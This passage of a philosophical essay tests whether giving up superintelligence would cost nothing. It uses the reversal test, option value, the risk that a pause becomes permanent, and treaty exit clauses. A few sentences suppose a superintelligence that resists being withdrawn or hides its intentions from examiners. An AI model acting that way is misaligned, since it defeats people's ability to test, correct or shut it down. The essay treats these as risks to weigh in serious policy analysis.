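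Conservatism can also count in favour of superintelligence, because existing people are among the things it values. Pugh and colleagues imagine Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting the many things he never did. Edward takes drugs that will stop his ageing and give him 30 more years. Pugh and colleagues argue that this conserves something valuable, much as masons conserve a building by replacing worn stone. They add that Cohen's view seems to favour extending existing lives over replacing people with new generations.

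If nobody finds a way to slow ageing, other people will have taken our places within about a century. Those people may be just as happy and talented as we are, but Cohen's whole point was that we shouldn't treat valuable things as replaceable. If superintelligence could save the people who exist, a conservative has to weigh them against the practices it would disrupt. (She also has a strong reason to avoid any risk that it would kill them.)

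If someone wants to preserve human life as it is, a permanent ban on superintelligence might even end a practice she values. Pugh and colleagues suggest that our readiness to improve ourselves is part of what is valuable about human nature, and people have been making better tools for longer than they have been writing. She could reasonably want to preserve this tradition without thinking that every possible tool belongs to it.

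### Keeping the bad with the good

Many existing things are bad, and conservatism would be unattractive if it protected them all. But when Cohen asked whether we should use genetics to eliminate envy, he said he would not want to eliminate all our bad features, partly because they belong to the "package" that makes us the particular creatures we cherish.

Preferring what exists can be reasonable. When a friend is often late because she stops to talk to everyone she meets, we may not want her to become punctual if that would make her a different sort of person. But we can't defend every fault this way. Pugh and colleagues describe Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. After therapy fails, he takes a drug that reduces the envy. He removes one existing feature to save another that he values far more, and it is hard to see why a conservative should object.

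Cohen also thought that justice always takes priority over conservation. Pugh and colleagues point out that this could support some kinds of enhancement. Cohen believed that people shouldn't be worse off because of bad luck, and nobody chooses to be born with less talent than others. If genetic enhancement could reduce inequalities in talent, his principles might require it.

Nebel sets a similar limit. Conservatism gives us no reason to preserve injustice and harm, because they are bad. Some existing arrangements mix good and bad, as ancient Egypt had both the pyramids and slavery. Nebel thinks the injustice and harm usually matter more in such cases, so we should get rid of them, though we may still have reason to regret losing the good things that go with them.

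Disease is clearly harmful, so someone who wants to give up a superintelligence that could find cures can't use conservatism to defend keeping disease. She has to point to other things the superintelligence would damage, and show that they are worth more than the lives it would save.

Another objection is that wanting to improve humanity is disloyal, as though we despised what we are now. Pugh and colleagues reply that replacing something is different from improving it. A man who leaves his wife for someone cleverer is disloyal to her, but parents who help their daughter learn are not.

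This reply helps the case for human enhancement more than the case for superintelligence, because a machine that takes over our work is not an improved version of us. Some people would feel that we had replaced ourselves with something cleverer. Whether they were right would depend on how we used it. For example, a family who hire a nurse for their grandmother aren't replacing her, but they might be replacing themselves with the nurse if they stopped visiting.

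### A bias towards the new

Bostrom and Ord don't discuss whether supporters of enhancement have the opposite bias, in favour of the new, and their test is badly suited to detecting it. An enthusiast for superintelligence wants more problem-solving capacity and opposes having less, so she passes the test without having to justify her view.

The reversal test can also be turned around to detect an extreme bias toward change. Someone who thought that both more and less intelligence would be an improvement would have to explain why the present level is worse than those just above and below it. A manager may have this bias if he merges two teams one year, separates them the next, and is sure each time that things will get better. But few supporters of superintelligence would welcome less intelligence as well as more.

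A better check would be to imagine that superintelligence was the old arrangement. Suppose a safe one had directed the world's research for two centuries, and a new movement wanted to switch it off and leave research to people. Its members might promise discoveries and kinds of art that nobody could yet foresee. If an enthusiast found this promise exciting from the builders of superintelligence but worthless from those who wanted to remove it, we could suspect her of favouring the new.

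She might reasonably answer that great problem-solving capacity makes valuable discoveries more likely, whether it is two days or two centuries old. This reason to prefer superintelligence wouldn't depend on novelty. But she would then have to defend the claim that more capacity does more good than harm, and couldn't rely only on the idea that new things often turn out better than people expect.

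Loss aversion may also help enthusiasts, though it usually favours the status quo. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or to take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. Others faced the same choice described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would certainly die, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. This time 78% chose the gamble.

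People were more willing to gamble when the experimenters described the outcomes as deaths. Bostrom and Ord mention a study in which even doctors' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer varied markedly depending on whether the researchers described the results in terms of survival or death. Bostrom starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and compares humanity to a patient with heart disease. An opponent who starts from the lives we now have, and asks whether we should risk them on a machine, describes the same gamble differently. Neither description is false, but either could affect our answer without giving us new information.

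We shouldn't dismiss intuitions on this subject, because they may contain the kind of practical wisdom that *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* defends. A preference for familiar food would have protected our ancestors from many poisons, and curiosity would have helped them find new things to eat. But both inclinations are far older than computers, and we can't use either to determine whether a particular machine would be harmful or beneficial.

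## Whether the test carries over from human enhancement to machines

Even if many opponents of superintelligence have a status-quo bias, the reversal test may be a poor way to detect it. Bostrom and Ord say that the test applies in principle whenever we evaluate a change in a continuous quantity. But they designed it for a medically safe treatment that would make people more intelligent. Superintelligence would be a far larger change, it would happen in machines, and it may arrive unless somebody prevents it. An opponent might cite any of these differences to explain why she rejects both more and less intelligence.

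### The size of the step

A woman in a room at 17°C might prefer 20°C, but she would refuse to heat the room to 35°C or cool it to freezing because both changes are too big.

A simple formula shows what goes wrong when we test only large steps. Suppose that the goodness of the consequences depends on a quantity x, whose present value is 50:

goodness = 100 − (x − 60)²

| Change | New value of x | Goodness |
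|---|---|---|
| 30 down | 20 | −1,500 |
| 5 down | 45 | −125 |
| None | 50 | 0 |
| 5 up | 55 | 75 |
| 30 up | 80 | −300 |

Someone who compared 50 with only 20 and 80 would be right to reject both changes. But 50 is not the best value, since raising it by any amount less than 20 would be an improvement.

Someone who rejects a step of 30 in either direction from 50 has to believe only that there is a peak somewhere between 20 and 80. If there is a single peak, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the chance of that is 60%. Someone who rejects a step of 1 in either direction has to believe that the peak lies between 49 and 51, which has a 2% chance. This is why, as Bostrom and Ord concede, the test is less definite for very large changes.

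A defender of the test can divide the rise to superintelligence into small steps and ask where the improvement stops, but this assumes that we could stop after any of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* casts doubt on that assumption by pointing out that an AI able to do much of the work of AI development could speed up the search for more efficient algorithms, which would make up for restrictions on hardware. It argues for conservative limits because nobody knows where the catastrophic thresholds are.

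In the example, a step to 55 might set off improvements that nobody could halt before 80. Staying at 50 would then be the best choice, even though 50 is not the best value. Similarly, a walker on a slope of loose stones may stay where she is, even though she would rather be ten metres lower, because she couldn't stop once she started to slide. She has a good reason not to move, but she would benefit from finding a way to stop.

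The formula also has only one peak. If goodness rose again beyond 80, a superintelligence at 150 might be better than anything below it. So a good reason for rejecting one very capable machine may not apply to every machine that is more capable.

### Which quantity to vary

Superintelligence would change several quantities at once, and the test gives different results depending on which one we choose. The reversal argument applied the test to the world's capacity to solve problems, but an opponent might say she cares about a different quantity.

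| Quantity | What an opponent of superintelligence has to explain |
|---|---|
| Average human intelligence | Nothing, unless she also opposes making people cleverer |
| Highest intelligence in existence | Why no mind should be cleverer than the cleverest people now alive |
| Capability of AI systems | Why today's systems are good enough, unless she wants weaker ones |
| Human share of control | Why human control matters so much |
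| Date when superintelligence arrives | Why "never" is better than a very late date |

Building a superintelligence would not by itself change any person's intelligence, so we can't infer much about machines from a view about average human intelligence. The highest intelligence in existence seems more relevant. We can ask an opponent of superintelligence whether the world would be better if nobody had ever been cleverer than an ordinary engineer. If she says no, she has to explain why the highest intelligence should stay at its present level. But if she would be happy for someone cleverer than Einstein to be born, she doesn't favour the present maximum, and her objection is to machines having the greater intelligence.

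If we vary the capability of AI systems, someone who is content with today's AI has more to explain. If she was content with the models of 2023 three years ago and is content with the models of 2026 now, her opinion has followed the status quo. If it changed because she learned something, such as that the newer models did less harm than she had feared, she should also be more open to next year's models, unless she can say why they will be different.

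She could also say that AI becomes harmful once people can no longer control it, so the best level is just short of that point. This explains why much more capability would be worse, but it makes today's level the best one only if AI is already just short of that point. If the point is further away, a ban at today's level gives up some safe improvements.

An opponent has a better answer if the quantity is the human share of control. If more human control is always better, the best share is all of it, and the present share is close to that. This is no coincidence, because for most of history only people could run a bank or a government, so they started with all the control. In Bostrom and Ord's example about equality, the person of average welfare is also at an optimum for a reason we can understand, but her welfare could move either way, whereas people who have all the control can only lose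 some.

However, people have already given machines some control. Autopilots fly aircraft, and programs approve or reject loans. If the opponent thinks people should take these tasks back, she passes the reversal test. If she thinks autopilots are sometimes better than pilots, she no longer believes that more human control is always better. She then has to explain why machines should have exactly as much control as they have now.

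She might reply that she means final control, the power to overrule machines or switch them off, which a pilot keeps when he turns on the autopilot. This is a sensible reply, but it gives her no objection to a superintelligence that people could always overrule. To oppose every superintelligence on these grounds, she would have to argue that people would lose final control even to one that otherwise turned out well.

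The fact that a quantity is already at its maximum or minimum also proves little by itself. In 1800 almost nobody travelled by steam, so an opponent of railways could have said that the share of journeys made without steam was already about as high as it could be. He would still have had to show that travelling without steam was worth more than travelling quickly. Anyone can find some quantity that is at its limit, so we also need a reason to care about that quantity.

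If we apply the reversal test to the date when superintelligence arrives, an opponent can answer that later is always better, which shows no bias toward the date we are heading for. Someone who opposes both speeding AI up and slowing it down has to explain why that date is best. The international agreement's drafters say that world leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, and Bostrom tries to do this with his models of the best launch date.

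Even if it is always better for superintelligence to arrive later, it doesn't follow that it is best for it never to arrive. If a bottle of wine improved every year forever, its owner would always do better to wait another year. But if he always waited, he would never drink it, which is the worst outcome. Someone who wants superintelligence never to arrive therefore has to compare never with very late dates, as well as late dates with early ones.

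### Cleverer people without cleverer machines

Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want smarter people but, for now, no superintelligent machines. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call human enhancement the most promising of several paths that humanity should explore after shutting down AI development. They don't expect enhanced people to have alien goals, because their brain architecture and emotions would be essentially the same as everyone else's. They think an AI would differ enormously from us in its thinking and motives, even if its developers had trained it to sound human.

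Yudkowsky and Soares think human intelligence is too low, and they oppose more capable machines because they expect those machines to kill everyone. Neither view assumes that the present level of human or machine intelligence is best, so the charge of status-quo bias doesn't apply. Someone who wanted cleverer people but no superhuman machines, ever, could also avoid the charge if she had a reason to treat machines differently.

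She could still be wrong to say that nothing would be lost. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the same website, that we can't. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could not have competed with a Model T. Human enhancement is still at an early stage, and they think it is a much more constrained way than AI to keep increasing intelligence. If they are right, enhanced people would probably find cures more slowly than a safe superintelligence would, and patients would die in the meantime.

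Enhanced people might eventually become as capable as the machines that a supporter of relinquishment wants to ban. If she thinks enhanced people's discoveries would improve the world, she has to explain why the same discoveries would not improve it if a safe machine made them. If she answers that people need to be needed, she has to weigh that need against the lives the machine could save sooner.

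### Level or trend

Bostrom and Ord's main example has a clear baseline, because without enhancement people will be about as intelligent next year as they are now. AI advances every month, so its status quo could mean either its present level or its present rate of progress.

Rents can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a tenant's lease raises his rent by 5% every year, and he asks to keep paying what he pays now. To keep his rent the same, his landlord would have to change the lease.

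In their footnote on height, Bostrom and Ord count stopping a trend as an intervention, with medical risks and costs of its own. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also stop a trend, to limit how capable AI becomes. If we treat AI the same way as height, an opponent of superintelligence is asking for a change, and a bias in favour of the present trend would work against her.

We can also apply the reversal test to the rate of progress. Suppose we ask someone who would leave AI companies alone whether it would be better if AI improved twice as fast. If she says that this would be reckless, but that slowing down would also be a mistake, she has to explain why the present rate is best. Nobody set that rate with the good of humanity in mind, and it depends on how many chips factories can make, how much money investors will risk and how fiercely companies compete.

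A variation on the double reversal test could show whether someone who defends the current rate of AI progress would accept any rate she found. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories and halves the rate of progress. A week earlier she would have opposed a law that halved it. If she now sees no reason to restore the old rate, even when doing so would be easy, she seems to favour the status quo, whatever it is.

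Supporters of a ban face a similar question about why AI should stop at one level rather than another. A treaty that froze AI would fix it at whatever level it had reached when governments agreed, so another year of negotiations would change the level. It would be odd if whichever level the treaty fixed happened to be the best one. Supporters can reply that every rule needs a line somewhere. A country can set its voting age at eighteen without believing that people suddenly gain good judgment at that age. This is a good defence of a ban, but supporters who use it concede that a somewhat higher level might have been better.

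Calling a future the status quo doesn't make it any better, so the choice of baseline affects only whose judgement we should suspect of status-quo bias, not whether anything would be lost.

### Quantities that change together

Bostrom and Ord vary one parameter at a time. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects that human beings are not collections of parameters that we can optimise separately. He thinks the reversal test offers a false choice between believing that human nature is already as good as it can be and endorsing cognitive enhancement.

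There are more choices than that, since someone can object because of transition costs or risk without claiming that human nature is perfect. Bostrom and Ord also don't assume that intelligence is a single ability, and they say their reasoning could apply to memory, verbal fluency or musical talent. Because they ask about overall consequences, we can include any effect that changing one ability has on the others.

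Still, Nordmann's point suggests a good answer to the test. The best level of machine capability may depend on the strength of our safeguards, such as laws and ways of checking what machines do. Suppose a society gets one point for each unit of capability and one for each unit of safeguards, but loses two points for each unit by which they differ:

| Capability | Safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|
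| 45 | 50 | 85 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 55 | 50 | 95 |
| 55 | 55 | 110 |

If capability and safeguards are both now at 50, raising or lowering capability alone makes things worse. The match need not be a coincidence, because people develop safeguards to suit the machines they have. Roads, speed limits and driving tests developed along with faster cars, so we would expect them to suit the cars of their time.

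An opponent of superintelligence who gives this answer passes the reversal test. But she should want both stronger safeguards and more capable machines, since the society is best off when both rise to 55. Her answer supports waiting until the safeguards are ready. It would support a permanent ban only if no safeguards could ever match a superintelligence. Even then, it would not show that a superintelligence with adequate safeguards would bring no benefit.

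Another part of Nordmann's argument makes machines look less objectionable than enhanced people. He distinguishes technologies that adapt the world to our limited bodies and minds, such as farming and plumbing, from those that would remove the limits. By this standard, a machine that discovered medicines and otherwise left people alone would be closer to plumbing than to genetic enhancement. But Nordmann also distrusts visions of abundance in which individuals no longer need their own ingenuity, and a superintelligence that did everything for us would fit that description.

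### Who has to explain what

Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of reversing the burden of proof. He complains that while someone who wants action against global warming has to produce evidence that the threat is real, Bostrom and Ord require people who refuse to prepare for an unknowable future to justify themselves. He compares this with creationists who say that schools should teach their doctrine unless biologists can prove evolution beyond doubt.

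The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Bostrom and Ord ask for an explanation rather than proof, and only from someone who has already judged that changes in both directions would be bad. A person who says she has no idea whether superintelligence would be good hasn't made that judgement. But it is reasonable to ask for a reason from someone who says that nothing would be lost by relinquishing it, since that is a confident claim about a future nobody has seen.

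Nordmann's criticism would apply to her too. In a footnote he says he is equally critical of opponents who accept the burden of proof and write lengthy arguments against enhancement. He thinks ethical concern is scarce and that we shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. One of his examples was Bostrom's argument that we should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050. That possibility was easier to dismiss in 2007 than now, when companies say they aim to build superintelligence and legislators have proposed a ban. But anyone who still agrees with Nordmann should decline to say what superintelligence would be like, and so can't say that we would lose nothing without it.

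Nordmann objects to the double reversal test for a different reason. He grants that his charge of a false choice doesn't straightforwardly apply to it, but thinks the test ignores ethical views based on neither consequences nor rules. On such a view, we might refuse enhancement because of what our history has made us. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they set out to judge only the consequences, which is enough to assess the claim that we lose nothing by relinquishing superintelligence.

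Clarke wants to modify the test rather than abandon it. The test clearly needs one modification for machines. Bostrom and Ord ask us to consider a change in the opposite direction but don't say how large either change should be. It would be better to consider small changes first and larger ones separately.

Clarke also says that Bostrom and Ord should clarify the burden of proof. We could do so by asking how strong a reason must be to overcome the initial improbability of a peak. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the present value is a peak, and an opponent offers evidence that is ten times as likely if it is a peak as if it is not. The chance rises to about 24%. If the evidence is a hundred times as likely, the chance rises to about 76%. A weak reason may therefore raise the chance of a peak without making one probable. A defender of the test can accept this, since the test is meant to make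 us look for such reasons, and we can then judge how good they are.

Finally, Clarke argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. They admit that its usefulness varies, and suggest it may change fewer minds about economic policy, perhaps because we have more experience of economic changes and are less biased about them. We have no experience of machines that greatly outperform us at nearly everything, so by this reasoning our intuitions about them need more checking. But inexperience also makes the test harder to use. Someone who has never sailed may not know whether a boat needs more sail or less, and we learn little about her biases from her guesses.

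### Costs already paid

In a chapter of *Size Matters* (2009), a volume on nanotechnology, Christian Weidemann argues that the double reversal test can obscure the practical question, which for many enhancements may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs.

Suppose a flood drives a family out of their house, and they rent another in a better district. When their old house is dry again, they decide not to go back. By then they have already paid for the move and the children have settled into new schools, so their decision to stay doesn't show that they should have moved if there had been no flood.

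The story of the worldwide illness and the research AI has the same weakness. Suppose that building the AI costs 30 units and that getting used to more research than before costs another 10. During the illness the AI restores research worth 50, so governments do well to build it. After the illness it provides extra research worth 25, so they do well to keep it. But in a world without the illness, the same AI would cost 40 and bring only 25:

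| Decision | Benefit | Cost still to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the AI during the illness | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Keep it after the illness | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| Build it with no illness | 25 | 40 | −15 |

Someone can therefore build the AI during the illness and refuse to switch it off afterwards, yet consistently oppose building it today.

Bostrom and Ord avoid most of this problem by assuming the gene therapy is safe and affordable. If building the AI cost nothing, the benefit would exceed the cost in all three cases. They could also repeat their point that a transition happens once while its benefits continue.

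This reply is weaker for superintelligence, because the costs of building one include the danger of switching it on for the first time. People who had lived safely with a superintelligence for a century would no longer face that danger. They would have good reason to keep it, and might be right that their world is better than one without it, but that alone would not justify our taking the risk of building one.

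## Irreversibility as a reason to refrain

An opponent of superintelligence can refuse to build it without claiming that anything about the present is best. She may think that nobody could withdraw a superintelligence once it existed. It might resist, or people might depend on it by then, and they couldn't unlearn how to make one. She would rather risk the mistake of not building one, because we could correct that by changing our minds next year.

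Someone who opposes building superintelligence because it can't be undone passes the reversal test. Asked why she rejects both more and less capacity to solve problems, she can say that she doesn't know which level is best, so she won't make a choice she can't take back. Similarly, a woman who is unsure whether she would like a tattoo does well to wait, even if she has no special liking for bare arms.

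The worry about irreversibility dates back to at least 1872, when the novelist Samuel Butler asked whether the rapid progress of machines should not be "checked while we can still check it" (quoted in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits*, 2026). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts it more briefly: "extinction is forever". The *Overview* argues that humanity could lose every galaxy it might have settled by going extinct, in reply to some enthusiasts who say that each year of delay loses one. It recommends developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. That is advice to delay, and it is less clear that irreversibility could justify giving up superintelligence for good.

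### What an open choice is worth

In economics, option value is the value of keeping a choice open until we know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) introduced the idea for decisions about developing natural land, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the model. A government can develop a valley now, which is permanent, or wait. If it waits, it will find out whether the valley is worth more developed or wild, and can then choose the better use.

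Option value is the average result of choosing after we know the facts, minus the best average result of choosing before. It can't be negative, because a government that learns nothing useful can still do what it would have done without waiting. The OECD lists uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn as its conditions. Fisher points out that without an opportunity to learn, postponing the decision would gain nothing.

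Suppose a successful superintelligence would be worth 100, a failed one 0, and the world without one 40. The chance of failure is one half, so launching now is worth 50 on average, while never launching is worth 40. We could also wait until we learn for certain whether a launch would be safe, which would lose 5 units of value. If it would be safe, we launch and get 100, and if not, we stay at 40. These outcomes average 70, so waiting is worth 65 after subtracting the loss.

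The option value is 20, since choosing with knowledge brings 70 and choosing without it brings at most 50. Waiting is better than launching now by 15, and better than never launching by 25. This gives the opponent a good reason not to launch today, but it is also a reason not to decide today that nobody ever will.

The results depend on the chance of failure:

| Chance of failure | Launch now | Wait and learn | Never launch |
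|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 89 | 40 |
| 50% | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| 95% | 5 | 38 | 40 |

At 10%, launching now is slightly better than waiting, even though nobody can undo it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be right. Irreversibility lowers the expected benefits of acting, which we then weigh against the costs as usual.

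At 95%, never launching comes out ahead because good news is too unlikely to be worth paying 5 for. But even then we would have no reason to stop later generations from looking, since they might find a cheaper way to learn. (How likely failure is, and whether extinction should count as far worse than 0, are separate questions.)

### Whether waiting would teach us enough

No real test would show for certain whether a superintelligence was safe. Suppose the chance of failure is again one half, and our test is right 70% of the time. Half the time the result is "safe", and launching is then worth 70. Otherwise we stay at 40. The average is 55, and after we subtract the 5 lost to the delay, waiting is worth the same as launching now. With a less accurate test, waiting would be worth less. If the test were no better than a coin toss, we would lose 5 and then launch anyway, which is worth 45.

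In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each imperfect test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody improved the systems between tests, one with a 20% risk would pass five tests in a row about 33% of the time, and one with an 80% risk would do so about 0.03% of the time. But a system with a 10% risk would pass all five about 59% of the time, so five passes would hardly help us tell it from the one with a 20% risk. Such tests are therefore better at identifying very dangerous systems than at showing that a system is safe enough.

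Waiting can also make a launch safer, because researchers go on working. In Bostrom's basic timing model, which counts only the expected life-years of people now alive, the best delay depends on how fast the risk falls. If the risk starts at 50%, his formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
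| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

When the risk of launching falls by only 1% a year, people die of other causes faster than the launch becomes safer, so waiting doesn't help them. A short delay is enough if the risk falls very fast, and long delays are best at rates in between. Under the model, it is best never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and hardly falls at all.

What we learn may also depend on what we build. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases in which we learn independently of development from cases in which we can learn only through development. Botanists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the land, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea. If we can learn only through development, the case for some development becomes stronger, and we have to ask how much we need.

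Researchers can study today's models without building anything more capable. But Bostrom expects them to learn fastest once they have a finished superintelligence to study. He imagines some weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, about a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that. He would therefore put the pause between building a superintelligence and deploying it. His plan requires developers to be able to contain the system during that pause. An oil company can cap an exploratory well, but if nobody could contain a superintelligence, building it would already be the irreversible step.

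*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length at different dates. Researchers who pause early can use what they learn to protect more of the later development. If they pause later, they have stronger models to help them and their knowledge has less time to go out of date, but development before the pause goes without that protection. An early pause is best if research is equally productive at both dates and its findings never lose their value.

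Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight. In their view, as of June 2026, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and building them had taught us a great deal about their benefits and dangers. This is some evidence that we can learn by building while our mistakes are small enough to survive, but much weaker evidence about a system whose first serious mistake might kill everyone.

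### How a pause could become permanent

Some pauses become permanent. If that happened in the worked example, we would have lost 5 by waiting to learn something and then stayed at 40 anyway, for a total of 35. If the chance of this is r, waiting is worth 65(1 − r) + 35r, or 65 − 30r. When r is one half, waiting is worth 50, the same as launching now. Waiting is still better than relinquishing superintelligence at once, which is worth 40, unless the chance of a permanent pause is at least five-sixths.

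Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. They include these:

- The pause comes too early, and people who conclude that it was pointless refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Development moves to military projects, secret programmes or less scrupulous countries.
- Governments create a strong apparatus of control to enforce the pause, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
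- Chips and algorithms go on improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.
- A brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban".

Some of these problems would make a pause shorter, but the last two could reinforce each other. The more chips and algorithms improved during a pause, the more dangerous lifting it would be, and the more reason governments would have to extend it. Governments might also have promised to wait for proof that a superintelligence was safe. If a capable system could hide its intentions from the people examining it, developers might never be able to provide that proof.

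A government could also postpone the decision forever without meaning to. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but finds the water too cold each time he reaches the edge. Delay could also continue because the people in charge keep changing. If they are usually neither very old nor very ill, they can wait a few decades for a safer launch. By then, younger people may have replaced them and have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless a single dominant actor or an international body controlled the timing.

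Status-quo bias could make a ban harder to lift. After fifty years of prohibition, most people would have known only a world without superintelligence. They might then keep a ban that they would never introduce if it didn't already exist.

How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. When a leading company delays its own launch, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government can sustain a moratorium for longer. Bostrom thinks such a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He thinks the danger is greatest with a strictly enforced international ban, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. But strict enforcement is also what would stop others from launching a dangerous system during the pause.

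Past moratoria have ended in both ways. In 1974, biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed most of them the next year under new safety rules. The American government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous in 2014, and lifted the pause in 2017. But bans on cloning human beings have lasted for decades in many countries. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its nuclear policy, and it closed its last nuclear plants in 2023. (An earlier German government had already planned to phase out nuclear power, so the moratorium was probably not the only cause.)

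The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. In 1963, the three countries agreed to a treaty banning all but underground tests, and it is still in force.

We can't tell from a few well-known cases how often moratoria become permanent, but we can see why some ended. The biologists who had paused their experiments wanted to resume them and were worried about a specific danger, which the new rules reduced. Many people who oppose human cloning object to cloning itself, so no discovery about its safety would satisfy them. A ban on superintelligence would have supporters of both kinds, and those who think it should never exist would have no reason to help end the ban.

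A ban can last for good reason, not only because it has become too rigid. In the worked example, half of all waits end with the discovery that a launch would be disastrous, and keeping the ban is then the right decision. The 30r we subtract is the loss from the other half, in which a permanent ban keeps us at 40 when we could have had 100.

### Keeping a prohibition revisable

Governments could make a ban less likely to become permanent by planning how it should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provided for countries that wanted to leave before then.

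A treaty's official duration is a poor predictor of how long it will last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2002. The Biological Weapons Convention also has unlimited duration, and no country has withdrawn from it.

Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. But if a treaty says nothing about ending or leaving it, a single country usually has no right to withdraw. If a treaty banning superintelligence had no exit clause, one government could therefore keep the ban in force by refusing to end it, even if every other government thought a launch had become safe.

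Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken.

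If a ban has a fixed term, governments have to make a decision to continue it rather than to lift it. This makes it harder for them to keep the ban out of habit, but they may also let it end too soon. The end date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and as Finke notes, companies that expected the limits to expire could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. Governments could ask a council of experts to decide when AI was safe enough, but they might not accept its judgement on such an important matter.

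Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that a regulator cap how far companies can scale up a technology in each period, and set later caps based on what everyone has learned. In their model, this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the companies privately know and however much risk they want to take. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters because a promise to lift a ban has little credibility if future regulators would be better off keeping the ban.

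The model assumes a regulator who wants what is best for society and can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor them. But their result suggests how to keep the benefits of caution without giving up the technology, whereas a permanent ban would stay the same whatever anyone discovered.

### Deaths during a delay

Humanity can revisit a decision not to build superintelligence, but many people will die before it does. At the present rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year pause. Superintelligence would not have prevented all of these deaths, but those it would have prevented can't be reversed. A five-year pause would have the same effect as relinquishment on someone with two years to live.

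*Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time doesn't run backwards, and distinguishes two more useful meanings: a loss may leave us less flexible in future, or it may take away something unique. Each death during a delay is the loss of someone unique, but the survivors can still choose whether to build superintelligence. If it killed everyone, we would lose every living person and nobody would be left to choose. The opponent is therefore right that the two mistakes are unequal, but she can't claim that all the harm done by waiting is reparable.

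*Irreversible and Catastrophic* recommends that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. But it adds that sometimes every option carries irreversible harms. When that happens, we have to compare the harms.

The worked example set the loss from waiting at 5, which includes the deaths during the delay. If that loss rose to 20, waiting would be worth 50, the same as launching now. Whether five years of deaths amount to a loss of more or less than 20 depends partly on whose lives we count. On an impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, because so many future lives are at stake. A person-affecting view leaves out most of those lives, so the deaths during a delay count for more.

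Better medicine could mean that fewer people die waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that we become confident the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait fifty years to launch superintelligence, when it would be much safer, because most people could expect to still be alive. Someone who wants a long pause therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing.

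### "Not yet" and "never"

An opponent could turn an argument for delay into one for relinquishment by saying, as Stop AI does, that nothing we learned would ever make a launch safe enough. If that is right, there is no point in waiting for better evidence. But it is a very strong claim about what researchers will be unable to discover in the next thousand years. The irreversibility of a launch doesn't support that claim and only explains why we should want good evidence before we launch.

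She could also say that she doesn't trust the people who will decide later. Suppose the chance of failure is 80%, so that launching now is worth 20, never launching is worth 40, and waiting to learn for certain is worth 47. If an impatient government launched before anyone had learned anything, the result would be worth only 15. If the chance of this were above about 22%, never launching would be better than waiting. A person who keeps no cigarettes in the house similarly gives up a choice because she doesn't trust herself to make it well later.

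This is probably the best argument from irreversibility to a permanent ban, but it works only if the ban would bind the people she distrusts. If they could repeal it, it would in practice be a pause of unknown length. If they couldn't, she would be making an irreversible choice herself, and could no longer argue that we could correct the ban if it proved to be a mistake. She might still prefer a ban that was very hard to repeal, because it would give later governments more time to think, but they would also be more likely to keep it after a launch had become safe.

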